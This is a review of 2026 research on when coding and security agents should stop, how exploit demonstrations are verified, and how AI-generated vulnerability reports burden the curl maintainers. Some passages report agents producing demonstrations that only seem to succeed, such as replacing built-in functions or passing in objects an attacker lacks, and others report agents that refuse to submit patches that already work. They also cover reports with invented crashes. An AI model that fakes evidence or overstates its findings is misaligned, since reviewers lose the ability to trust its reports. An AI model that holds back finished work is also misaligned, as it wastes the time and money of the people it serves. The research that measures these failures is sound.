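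On OlympiadBench, a set of competition math problems, the model Phi-3 normally answered 16% correctly. When it used the method to abandon 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for other methods of choosing which to abandon. For Qwen2.5, which normally answered 43% correctly, the figures were 91% and 75%. Abandoning so many problems also meant fewer correct answers in total. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would have answered 10 and got about 6 right, compared with 16 if it had answered them all. The method saved most of the computing that a model would save by refusing the same share of problems before starting: 63–86% of it when the model abandoned 10% of the problems, and 92–95% when it abandoned 90%. The small network learned from problems whose answers a program could check, so the method depends on a good oracle during training but not afterwards.

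Fisch and colleagues used Doval's version to decide which of several models should answer a question. The system always has an initial estimate of each model's chances and can get a better one by accepting a penalty. On math problems, a model makes the better estimate by reading the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of the candidate's reasoning. The total loss is the penalties for estimates plus the reward lost by choosing the wrong model. Averaged over a range of penalty sizes, it was 0.105 for their method, 0.117 for using only initial estimates and 0.128 for always getting better ones. Their method incurred about 70% less in penalties than always getting better estimates. A simpler rule that got better estimates only when the initial ones were close did equally well on the math problems with the same budget, and slightly worse in two other domains.

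Several other methods ask a model the same question repeatedly and stop once one answer is clearly the most frequent. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test for this and points out that an earlier stopping rule ignored the extra errors that come from checking the results after every sample. *CITE* (2026) keeps the chance of misidentifying the most frequent answer below a set level, no matter when sampling stops. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using information about how widely the model's answers varied on past questions.

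If a question has two possible answers, the model gives one of them 70% of the time, and the acceptable error is 5%, sampling can stop when one answer is four ahead of the other. The 5% is the chance of misidentifying the model's more common answer. If that answer is wrong, the method will still settle on it about 95% of the time, and taking more samples makes that outcome more likely.

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to single actions within an agent's run. It trains a stopping rule to predict when the action the agent would take now matches the one it would choose after reasoning in full. This can shorten the reasoning behind each step, but if the full reasoning leads to a bad action, the rule is trained to stop as soon as the agent would take that action.

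## Stopping too late, too early or never

An agent fixing a bug can stop at the wrong time in three ways. It may have a working fix after ten minutes but keep testing for an hour, submit a fix that doesn't work yet, or spend its whole budget on a bug it was never going to fix. Under optimal stopping theory, an agent would weigh the expected benefit of each further step against the resources it uses, but an agent that can't recognize success has little basis for that comparison. Several experiments in 2026 measured the losses from these mistakes and tested whether checks that use few resources could prevent them.

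### Work after success

Coding agents often keep working after their own tests pass. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied what this extra work achieves in *Done, But Still Working*, using about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They recovered the patch (the agent's changes to the code) as it stood after each command, ran the hidden tests on it and added up the cost to that point. The agents never saw the test results. The researchers could then use these records to calculate what a stopping rule would have submitted and saved, without running the model again.

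The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. In mini-SWE-agent, its own tests passed in 60% of runs. It then ran about 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had when its tests passed. In SWE-agent, its tests passed in 90% of runs, and the work after that accounted for 66% of the cost of those runs.

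A simple rule is to stop once the tests have passed twice on the same patch. On 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent, this saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share of issues solved by 1.0 percentage point. Yang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat quality as preserved only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2 points. The interval included losses larger than that, so the rule did not meet the standard. An earlier analysis had met it, but its scoring left out some of the agents' edits, so the hidden tests ran on incomplete patches.

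The agent's own tests are a weak oracle. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs that the rule stopped. Most of these false accepts did no harm, because the agent would have submitted a failing patch anyway. Among the mini-SWE-agent runs that passed their own tests, 25–34% did so with a failing patch, but only 2–6% went on to repair it. Stopping early loses a success only if the later work would have produced one. Yang and colleagues write the effect as

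change in success rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*.

*r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The net repair rate, *δ*, is the share of those changes that would have fixed a failing patch, minus the share that would have broken a working one. In SWE-agent, *r* was 0.88, *u* was 0.40 and *δ* was 0.08. Out of 100 runs, the rule would stop 88, and the agent would have changed its patch in about 35 of them. If those changes had fixed four patches and broken one, there would be three fewer successes with the rule, close to the measured loss of 2.8 points.

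In mini-SWE-agent, the net repair rate was similar, at 0.07, but the agent changed its patch in only 10% of stopped runs. The loss over all its runs was 0.3 points. After its tests had passed twice, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it fixed, so stopping it then raised its success rate by 0.9 points. An operator can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary logs, but measuring *δ* requires hidden tests. Without them, the operator can see how often the agent changes its work but not whether the changes improve it.

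Asking the agent whether to stop did not help. When Yang and colleagues asked it at the first passing test whether it would submit now, it agreed only 6–7% of the time across 439 questions, even though 61–72% of the patches it chose to keep working on would have passed the hidden tests. Another copy of the model, given only the issue, the patch and the test output, was also too cautious. It recommended more work on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct. Following its advice saved 14.0% of the cost, compared with 20.8% for the twice-passed rule on the same runs.

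Fine-tuning the model on its own runs, cut off at the second pass, worked better. The model learned to stop by itself, which saved 30% with an average loss of 1.2 points. A version trained to stop at random points quit so readily that it solved only 2.2% of issues.

These results come from open models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and may not hold for the strongest commercial agents. The rule also does not help agents that seldom run a project's tests. Four of the eight models ran those tests and got a pass in at most 6% of runs.

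### Submission before success

An agent that stops too early saves computation but returns an answer it hasn't shown to be correct. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a system that accepts an agent's claim to be finished only if the agent gives evidence for each part of its answer.

Suppose an agent has to work out how much a shop's sales rose between March and April. It must give the figure, cite the two tool results it used and name the operation, here subtraction. An ordinary program then checks that both results exist, come from successful calls and concern the right shop and months. It also repeats the subtraction and compares its answer with the agent's. If any check fails, the program returns the reason to the agent, and the run continues.

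The main comparison started each of 22 tasks from two points, one where the agent already had all the evidence and one where something was missing or wrong but the agent could still repair it, such as a failed tool call or a result for the wrong dates. Each stopping policy was run three times from each point, for a total of 66 complete starts and 66 incomplete ones. The existing controller in the table uses a permissive critic to approve completion. The model judge reads the full record of the run.

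| Stopping policy | Unsupported endings from incomplete starts | Supported answers from all starts | Complete starts wrongly held back | Average decision turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 0 of 66 | 1.09 |
| Model judge | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 21 of 66 | 2.34 |
| Evidence required | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 0 of 66 | 1.99 |

Requiring evidence eliminated the unsupported endings without reducing the number of supported answers. Compared with the controller, it added an average of 0.90 decision turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.34 seconds and about a quarter of a cent per run. The model judge took more turns than either method but still let through 18 bad endings and held back 21 good runs.

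It is easier to prevent an agent from finishing with an unsupported answer than to get it to produce a supported one. Assuming all 66 complete starts led to supported answers, runs with the evidence requirement produced 31 supported answers from the incomplete starts, compared with 26 for runs with the controller. The other 35 runs with the evidence requirement ended without an accepted answer, within a budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls.

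The tasks were synthetic, and Liu designed most of the faults to match what the program checks, which favors the system. All runs used one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The check can show that an answer follows from the recorded evidence, but not that the evidence is true. Somebody also has to list the required parts of the answer beforehand. That is simple in the sales task, but no such list exists for a search for every vulnerability in a program.

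### Work on a run that will never succeed

Failed runs often use more tokens than successful ones. On one set of coding tasks in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), agents used an average of 697,700 tokens on tasks they failed to solve and 258,700 on those they solved. Hard tasks take longer whatever the outcome, which explains part of the gap. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents that succeeded with agents that failed at the same task, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. A long run is therefore poor evidence that an agent should give up.

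Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfectly informed stopping rule, which could read the hidden tests, would cut the cost of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent by 75%. Just over half of that saving would come from stopping at the first correct patch, and the rest from immediately abandoning the 30% of runs that never produced one.

Security work has the same problem. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a simulated intrusion in an isolated test network, while a second copy of the model judged whether each step had succeeded. One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned 20 steps and completed 16. It tried one of the others 15 times, using about 260,000 of the run's 1.25 million tokens without producing the evidence that the judge required. When an expert supplied the plan, three models completed all nine steps of the exercise using 129,000–190,000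 tokens each, fewer than the first agent had used on that one failed step.

In that case, the judge correctly rejected every attempt. But a system that retries after each rejection needs a separate condition for stopping.

Heavy spending also doesn't show that an agent is getting closer to success. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same model ten tasks, each of which required finding an input that crashes a program. The model succeeded at all ten for a total of $8.58 in the OpenCode scaffold, but at only five for $49.34 in Cybench. An operator who saw only the bills could easily have chosen the less effective scaffold, though the exact gap is uncertain because each task was run only once.

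Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested whether a cheap controller could save money by deciding when an agent should check its work or give up. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on 21 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its software consulted the controller every ten steps, after repeated failures, when the agent seemed to be repeating itself, and whenever the agent asked to finish. Before a finish request, the controller could tell the agent to continue, investigate or change its approach, or it could abandon the run. When the agent asked to finish, the controller could accept or ask for verification.

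The main controller was Jev 1.13, a small model that chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability. Vats compared it with no controller, a set of fixed rules, a small general-purpose model (Claude Haiku 5.5) and a placebo. The placebo chose options at random, each at the same rate as Jev had in earlier runs. Each setup attempted every task three times, making 315 runs in total.

| Controller | Success rate | Cost relative to no controller | Verification requests per run |
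|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 1.00 | none |
| Placebo | 71.4% | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Jev | 73.0% | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Small general model | 76.2% | 1.47 | 1.30 |

Jev raised the cost by 19% (95% confidence interval 2–36%) with no gain in success. Its own fees were about 0.1% of the spending, and the increase came from the work it prompted and from longer runs in general. With only 21 tasks, a change in the success rate of about 11 points in either direction can't be ruled out, so the cost result is firmer. The placebo showed that Jev's choices raised the cost, since interruptions alone did not.

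None of the controllers abandoned a run, though the placebo could not have, because Jev had never done so in the earlier runs. Without a controller, 10 of the agent's 17 failures ended at a time or spending limit. The agent failed one task, which involved building the game Doom for a different type of processor, in all 15 attempts, reaching the time limit in 11 and the $1 cap in four. Without a controller, it spent about a quarter of its total budget for the 21 tasks on that one.

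### Why a good ranking can lead to bad interventions

Jev could to some extent tell runs that passed from runs that failed. Given one finish request from each, it rated the passing run as more likely to be complete 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But Jev's probabilities were much too low. In the runs without a controller, 46 of 53 finish requests (87%) were correct, while Jev's average probability was 50%. It would have asked for verification in 29 runs, but 23 of those (79%) had already succeeded, so verification could have helped at most six. A stricter threshold would avoid some of the unnecessary requests. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about choosing an agent's tools before a run, where a ranking doesn't show how many are worth including.

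An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure, and it ranked runs correctly 94% of the time on the same measure. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38%.

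Zhang's formula for the gain from self-correction, (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*, also applies to runs instead of answers. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded about 11% of the time (*a*), and the intervention turned about 12% of its failures into successes (*r*) and 56% of its successes into failures (*h*). The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 points. In the full test, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The intervention helped only because the agent rarely succeeded without it. With the same *r* and *h*, it would do harm whenever the agent failed less than about 82% of the time.

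A prediction can also score well without distinguishing between attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent solves one issue in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A monitor that gives every run of the easy issue the same high score and every run of the hard issue the same low score would rank a success above a failure 90% of the time, counting ties as half, even though its scores would not show which run of the easy issue was going to fail.

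In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, several kinds of predictor could separate hard issues from easy ones slightly better than chance. When used to tell successful runs from failed runs of the same issue, the predictors were correct about 50% of the time, which is roughly chance.

This makes it hard to gain anything by restarting. If the limit is 75,000 tokens and a monitor ends a run after 20,000, the replacement has 55,000 left, must explore the code again, and is no more likely to be a good run than the first. Letting the first run continue solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold. Abandoning a hard issue without restarting can still save the rest of the budget. But if the monitor can detect only difficulty, the operator would do better to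 screen out hard issues before the run starts and save the first 20,000 tokens too.

### What a check has to save

An extra check costs money on every run but can improve the outcome only of runs that would otherwise have ended badly. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the break-even condition for a monitor that abandons runs. The monitor lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of running costs it saves is greater than the share it adds plus the share of successful runs it stops by mistake.

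One study tested early stopping by replaying coding runs with several monitors. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 was the best at ranking Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. Stopping some of them early saved 16.0% of the running costs, but Opus 5's checks added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. As a result, the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%. Another monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $33.20 to use on a batch of runs that had cost $28.44.

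Liang and colleagues' own monitor consists of small models trained on past runs with known outcomes, and each check costs about $0.00024. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the agent GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes. On SWE-bench Pro, where tasks are more expensive, it lowered the same agent's cost per solved task by 24.2% but stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Whether the saving justifies losing those runs depends on the value of a solved task, which cost per solved task doesn't measure.

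The same question applies to an agent's own extra testing. In SWE-agent, the work that the twice-passed rule would have cut used 54% of the budget and solved about three more issues per 100 runs. An operator might accept that if failures are expensive, especially since stopping earlier also gives human reviewers less-tested patches.

The evidence requirement in Liu's study cost little for each unsupported ending it prevented, partly because so many runs would otherwise have ended that way. It cost about a quarter of a cent per run, or roughly 33 cents over 132 runs, and prevented 40 unsupported endings at less than a cent each. If only one run in 100 would have ended that way, at the same cost per run, each prevented ending would have cost about 25 cents. An operator who wants to work out this cost for another agent has to estimate how often its runs end without support, which requires an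 oracle for at least a sample of them.

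## What counts as proof that a vulnerability is real

A tester can check a suspected vulnerability by running the attack, but what the run proves depends on what the tester looks for. A program can crash or print a success message for reasons unrelated to the flaw an agent claims to have found.

### From a suspicion to a demonstration

The weakest evidence is a plausible reading of the code, in which an agent or a scanner traces how an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation. This shows only that the suspicion is worth testing, since such a reading can report a vulnerability that doesn't exist or miss one that does. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a small Java program that stores a user's input in a table under one key, fetches a harmless constant from another key and passes the constant to a system command. Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, wrongly reported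 that the user could inject a command, because they tracked the input into the table and a value out of it without checking that the two were the same.

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, found the right lines in a file-reading library but dismissed a real bug. It reasoned that the program reserved memory for a certain number of items and then wrote that same number. It overlooked that the program calculates how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. The result can exceed the largest number the machine can store and wrap around to a small one, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

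A crash shows that the program failed on a particular run, but not that the suspected flaw caused the failure. One test for a flaw in Rust's standard library treated a "panic", Rust's way of halting after an error, as proof of the flaw. The test was designed to panic, so it reported the flaw in the repaired version too.

Memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer and Valgrind give more specific evidence. They monitor a running program and report illegal reads and writes, including some that don't cause a crash. A report shows that the program misused memory and where. But the error may not be the one the agent described, so the system Zheng and colleagues built also checks that the location and cause match the claim. They ran this check on 957 suspected out-of-bounds accesses and found two false positives. The check rejected some of the 957, so these figures don't give its precision.

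Even a correct report may describe a bug that no attacker could use. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) point out that the test may run with privileges that an attacker lacks, and that reading a single byte out of bounds is hard to exploit by itself.

A tester can check whether an attacker gains anything by planting a random secret in a protected file. An agent that returns the secret has almost certainly read the file, since it is very unlikely to guess the secret. But it may have used access that a real attacker would not have. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) planted a file to test JavaScript packages for flaws that let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder. On packages with known flaws, they rejected six demonstrations that had read the file. Five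 of the six relied on non-public code, such as the package's internal functions or its tests.

Other attacks change something instead of revealing it, so the tester defines a side effect in advance, such as a new file that only an injected command would create. The side effect is good evidence if the target program produced it, but the agent may have produced it itself. In some demonstrations that Ni and colleagues rejected, the agent had replaced a built-in function with its own version, often to imitate an operating system or component that the test machine lacked.

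*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such signals mislead, using 20 known flaws in Java projects. The agent wrote a program to demonstrate each flaw and had to check for the side effect before printing a success marker. Of 338 runs, 116 passed the automatic checks, but only 65 of those had reached the code known to be vulnerable. Even reaching that code isn't conclusive, because a program can run a faulty line without triggering the fault.

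None of this evidence isolates the flaw that caused the result. The patched counterfactual does this by running the same attempt on a repaired version of the program. *P2Patch* (2026) gives the condition, which for an attempt *e* amounts to:

run(vulnerable version, *e*) = reproduced, and run(repaired version, *e*) = blocked.

If an input crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one, and the two versions differ only in the repair, the crash must depend on something the repair changed. However, *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports inputs that also crashed the repaired version, which can happen when the same region of code contains a second flaw. In that case, the agent has found a real vulnerability, but the attempt fails this comparison.

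A flaw that depends on timing can cause the opposite mistake, because it doesn't appear on every run. An attempt to trigger it may fail on the repaired version by chance, even if the repair did nothing. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) therefore runs each attempt ten times. The chance of missing an unrepaired flaw in all ten runs is about 0.1% if it appears in half of all runs, but 35% if it appears in one run in ten.

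An agent looking for unknown flaws has no patched version of the program to compare against. It could write a patch itself, but then it would have designed both the attack and the control, and a patch that merely rejected that one input would pass the test. Comparing against a patched version is therefore most useful for reproducing flaws that developers have already fixed.

### Chen's audit of published reproductions

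Researchers who reproduce known flaws can usually obtain the repaired version, but they don't always test it. For *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), Bo Chen collected 104 papers on using language models to reproduce, exploit or repair vulnerabilities. Of these, 59 had code or data that was still publicly available. Chen tried to run the materials from 18 papers. The stated workflow ran to completion without changes for ten of them, and for one more after Chen installed missing software.

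The main part of the audit covered all 102 cases in a benchmark that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino published in 2025. Each case has a script that builds a vulnerable program and tries to trigger one flaw, identified by its number in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. In 58 cases, the CVE number in the script differed from the one on its folder. In some of these cases, the script also tested a different flaw from the one the folder named.

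Before running the cases, Chen wrote down the behavior that each flaw should cause. The main round of 87 runs produced 34 signals, such as a crash or a success message, and 23 of them matched the expected behavior. Chen then applied two controls to as many cases as possible:

- **Harmless input.** Chen replaced the attack with input that should do nothing. Of 19 cases, nine stopped giving the signal and seven still gave it. The other three had no usable result.
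- **Repaired program.** Chen ran the same attack after the official fix. Of 30 cases with a verdict, including four from a pilot round, the signal disappeared in ten and persisted in 20.

A crash can look like proof of a vulnerability even when it has a different cause, as happened with the encryption library OpenSSL. The real flaw, CVE-2020-1967, lets a malformed message crash a program while it is setting up an encrypted connection. The benchmark's script ran without errors and produced a crash, as expected, but it also crashed OpenSSL 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix. The script, which included the comment "simulate vulnerability", had called one of the library's functions directly with an empty argument instead of sending a malformed message. Such a call can crash any version.

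The two controls catch different mistakes. A script that read the program's version number and reported a vulnerability would pass the repaired-program control, but it would fail the harmless-input control because it would report the same thing for any input. In the audit, two signals that matched the expected behavior disappeared after the fix but also appeared on harmless input.

The scripts also missed successful attacks. In one case, the attack on the logging library Log4j worked, but the script reported failure because it checked for a file that the attack never created.

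Chen used the repaired-program control to judge the scripts' own success messages:

| | Signal disappeared after the fix | Signal persisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script reported success | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Script did not report success | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The messages had a sensitivity of 60% (95% confidence interval 31–83%) and a specificity of 45% (26–66%). A success message therefore multiplied the odds that the signal was specific to the flaw by 1.09 (0.60/0.55), raising the probability from 33% (10 in 30) to 35% (6 in 17).

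These rates are measured against the repaired-program control, which can itself be wrong. Five of the ten signals that disappeared did not match the flaw's expected behavior. For a few system libraries, the outdated package sources contained no fix, so the supposedly repaired program may still have had the flaw. The rates also do not show how the scripts perform on runs that produce no signal, because all 30 cases had produced some kind of signal.

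Of the 23 signals in Chen's case-by-case results that matched the expected behavior, two passed every control, 14 failed at least one, and seven failed none but lacked a usable result from at least one. At least two of the 23 were therefore sound reproductions. Chen describes the study as exploratory. The case-level results come from a single benchmark, so they are not an estimate of how often published reproductions are wrong.

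### An oracle for each class of flaw

For flaws that nobody has fixed yet, researchers can reuse one oracle across a whole class. Ni and colleagues did this for four classes of flaw in JavaScript packages. In their system, LLMVD.js, an agent proposes a flaw and writes a demonstration, and a program then checks whether the demonstration produces a side effect expected for that class. The agent gets up to three attempts. Ni and colleagues inspected every demonstration that passed.

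They tested LLMVD.js on 517 benchmark packages with known flaws and on 260 newly released packages that a text search had flagged as suspicious.

| Class of flaw | What the oracle looks for | Known flaws: passed | Held up | New packages: passed | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading forbidden files | Contents of a planted file | 158 | 152 | 37 | 6 |
| Running system commands | A file the command leaves behind | 130 | 124 | 26 | 17 |
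| Running injected code | A call to a marker function | 34 | 30 | 17 | 12 |
| Altering shared objects | A changed property | 168 | 127 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 490 | 433 | 84 | 36 |

The oracles' precision was 88% on the packages with known flaws and 43% on the new ones. A drop is expected because real flaws are rarer in new packages. The new packages may also have given the agent more opportunities for invalid demonstrations. Ni and colleagues applied strict rules during the inspection and were still examining the rejected cases, so the 43% may be too low.

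Many of the invalid demonstrations shared a mistake that a better oracle could catch. Ni and colleagues rejected the demonstrations for 69 packages across the benchmark and a private set with known flaws. For 34 of those packages, the agent had passed in one of JavaScript's built-in objects, which an outside attacker usually can't do.

Shakevsky and colleagues designed their oracles around what an attacker gains rather than the type of flaw. Their system, Antiproof, covers six capabilities: running code, reading a file, writing a file, making a server send a request, bypassing a login and stopping a service. One oracle can therefore serve many classes of weakness. The oracle for running code applies to nine of the ten classes that attackers exploited most in 2025.

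The agent connects to the test system over a network, so it can't edit the oracle. People also review each oracle and test system. To prove that it can make a server send a request, the agent must get the server to deliver a secret to a listening program. The agent knows this secret, so the oracle must also check that the secret came from the server, not the agent.

Antiproof scanned 50 widely used open-source projects for $2,828 and found 17,574 suspicious code locations. For 1,212 of them it produced a proof of vulnerability, which shows that the program breaks a security rule under special monitoring. It also produced 510 proofs of exploitability, which show that an attacker gains one of the six capabilities on a running system. Shakevsky and colleagues selected 100 findings for manual review and had received 12 CVE numbers when they published. They do not report what share of the reviewed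 findings were confirmed, so the precision of the 510 accepted proofs is unknown.

The oracles do not cover cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, or any other harm outside the six capabilities. They also often miss flaws in business logic. For example, if an online shop lets a customer use the same discount code twice, the program doesn't crash or reveal a secret, and whether this is a flaw depends on what the shop intended. To build an oracle for it, someone would have to write down the shop's own rules.

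Design flaws can be just as hard to demonstrate. A program that uses weak encryption may work as its developers intended, and proving the harm could require breaking the encryption. Developers can also dispute a successful demonstration if they never meant the program to withstand that kind of attacker.

### Agents that filter false alarms

When nobody can run a demonstration, an agent has to judge a suspected flaw by reading the code. Xiong and Zhang tested three agent frameworks this way, each with three models. They used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 vulnerable and 1,325 safe. Among the safe programs, 98.3% set off a false alarm in at least one of four scanners. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that share to 6.3%.

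The same combination also dismissed 314 (22%) of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it finished examining. If those rates held for 1,000 alarms, 100 of them real, the agent would keep 78 real alarms and 57 false ones. The share of real alarms would rise from 10% to 58%, but the agent would dismiss 22 real flaws.

The agent's mistakes depended heavily on the class of flaw. It dismissed about 1% of the programs in which an attacker could inject database commands and 2% of those that allowed system commands, but 77% of those with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, a related class. An agent can recognize an injection flaw by following the attacker's input through the code. Judging encryption requires outside knowledge of which methods are weak, and the agent sometimes treated the alarm as a matter of best practice rather than a vulnerability. Weak encryption and hashing are also hard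 to demonstrate by running the program, so an operator who lets the agent delete alarms may have no later check to catch its mistakes.

Exploring the code helped the stronger models. In a separate test on 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 real ones. Without agent tools, the same model recognized only eight false alarms, whether or not it was given the files that the agent had read. Two people labeled the alarms by reading the code and initially disagreed on seven, so the test measures agreement with their judgment.

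DeepSeek Chat, by contrast, left fewer false alarms on the OWASP Benchmark without an agent framework (11.2%) than with any of the three (13.1–15.8%). In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed a false alarm by itself but reported a vulnerability when it used SWE-agent, often because it had moved on from the original alarm to other possible problems, such as error messages that reveal too much.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

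One working demonstration proves that a vulnerability exists, but no comparable test can prove that none remains, since a failed attempt rules out at most one attack. Shakevsky and colleagues say that when their oracles reject a proof, the attacker may still have the capability that the proof failed to demonstrate.

A failure to prove exploitability is hard to interpret. Antiproof produced 190 proofs of vulnerability and 65 proofs of exploitability for OpenBSD, compared with 180 and three for FreeBSD. FreeBSD's bugs may be harder to exploit, or the agent may have been worse at exploiting them, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

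Running the search for longer doesn't remove the problem. Even a residual risk estimate for a fuzzer covers only errors that the fuzzer can detect. An agent may also spend its budget in the wrong places. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents discovered 39–60% fewer real vulnerabilities when the researchers added harmless decoys that took a lot of work to rule out.

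The same asymmetry limits what a successful repair proves. If an attack works before a fix and fails afterward, the fix has blocked that attack, but others may still work. In 2026, GNU InetUtils developers fixed a flaw in the software's remote login server that let attackers in without a password. A second vulnerability, disclosed four weeks after the first, could be exploited through input that the fix had failed to filter.

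## When people must check vulnerability reports and patches

A program can confirm some flaws by running an attack, but the oracle that decides whether a flaw matters and whether a patch is fit to release is usually a person. If reviewers don't have time to judge all of a week's reports, they must leave some unjudged, spend less time on each, or find a way to receive fewer.

Language models have cut the cost of producing vulnerability reports far more than the cost of judging them. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming half an hour per finding, reviewing them all would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time. That is about $36 per finding, compared with 9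 cents for the scan. For curl, Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days.

### curl's reports in 2025 and 2026

curl has an estimated 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying for vulnerability reports through the platform HackerOne. Over nearly seven years it received 87 reports that it confirmed as vulnerabilities, and the reporters earned more than $100,000. In the years before 2025, more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real.

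In 2025 that share fell below 5%. By July, about a fifth of the year's submissions were what Stenberg (2025) called "AI slop" in *Death by a thousand slops*. In his slides, he shows that the faulty function, the crash, and the debugging session in one such report were all made up.

Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per genuine vulnerability when only one report in 20 identifies one. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

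Reporters risked almost nothing by submitting, and the average reward was about $1,150, so even a report with a 5% chance of success was worth about $57 to someone who had only prompted a model. Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, to remove that incentive. Money can't fully explain the rise, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar increase for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid for reports.

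The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day. Nearly all the reporters used AI, and most of the reports were competent. In an informal poll, developers on more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools mattered more than curl's change of rules.

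The team now read six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, down from 20. But it had twice as many reports to read, and Stenberg notes that a good report takes longer to judge than a bad one. For each confirmed vulnerability, somebody also has to write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. In May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on the queue.

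The curl team then began to ration its attention. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he also wrote that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it. Since October 26, the team has asked reporters, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, to file flaws of low or medium severity in public. Outsiders can then help assess the flaws, but attackers can also read about them before a fixed version is released.

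GitHub also restricted private vulnerability reports that month. In *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) took the restrictions as an admission that a process relying on human maintainers does not scale.

### What "false positive" can mean

Early in November 2026, the curl project received reports of 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts.

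| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug with no security consequence | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was 11% if only confirmed vulnerabilities count as correct findings, and 91% if any real defect counts. The "false positive rate" for this batch could therefore accurately be reported as either 89% or 9%. Only one finding resembled the invented reports of 2025. It had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described.

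An invented report wastes all the time that people spend on it. A report of a real bug helps the project, but if the reporter calls the bug a vulnerability, the maintainers have to assess it as one before they can treat it as an ordinary bug. Many recent reports to curl depend on combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The 45 findings came with programs to reproduce them, so the maintainers could see the behavior for themselves, but they still had to decide whether it could hurt anyone.

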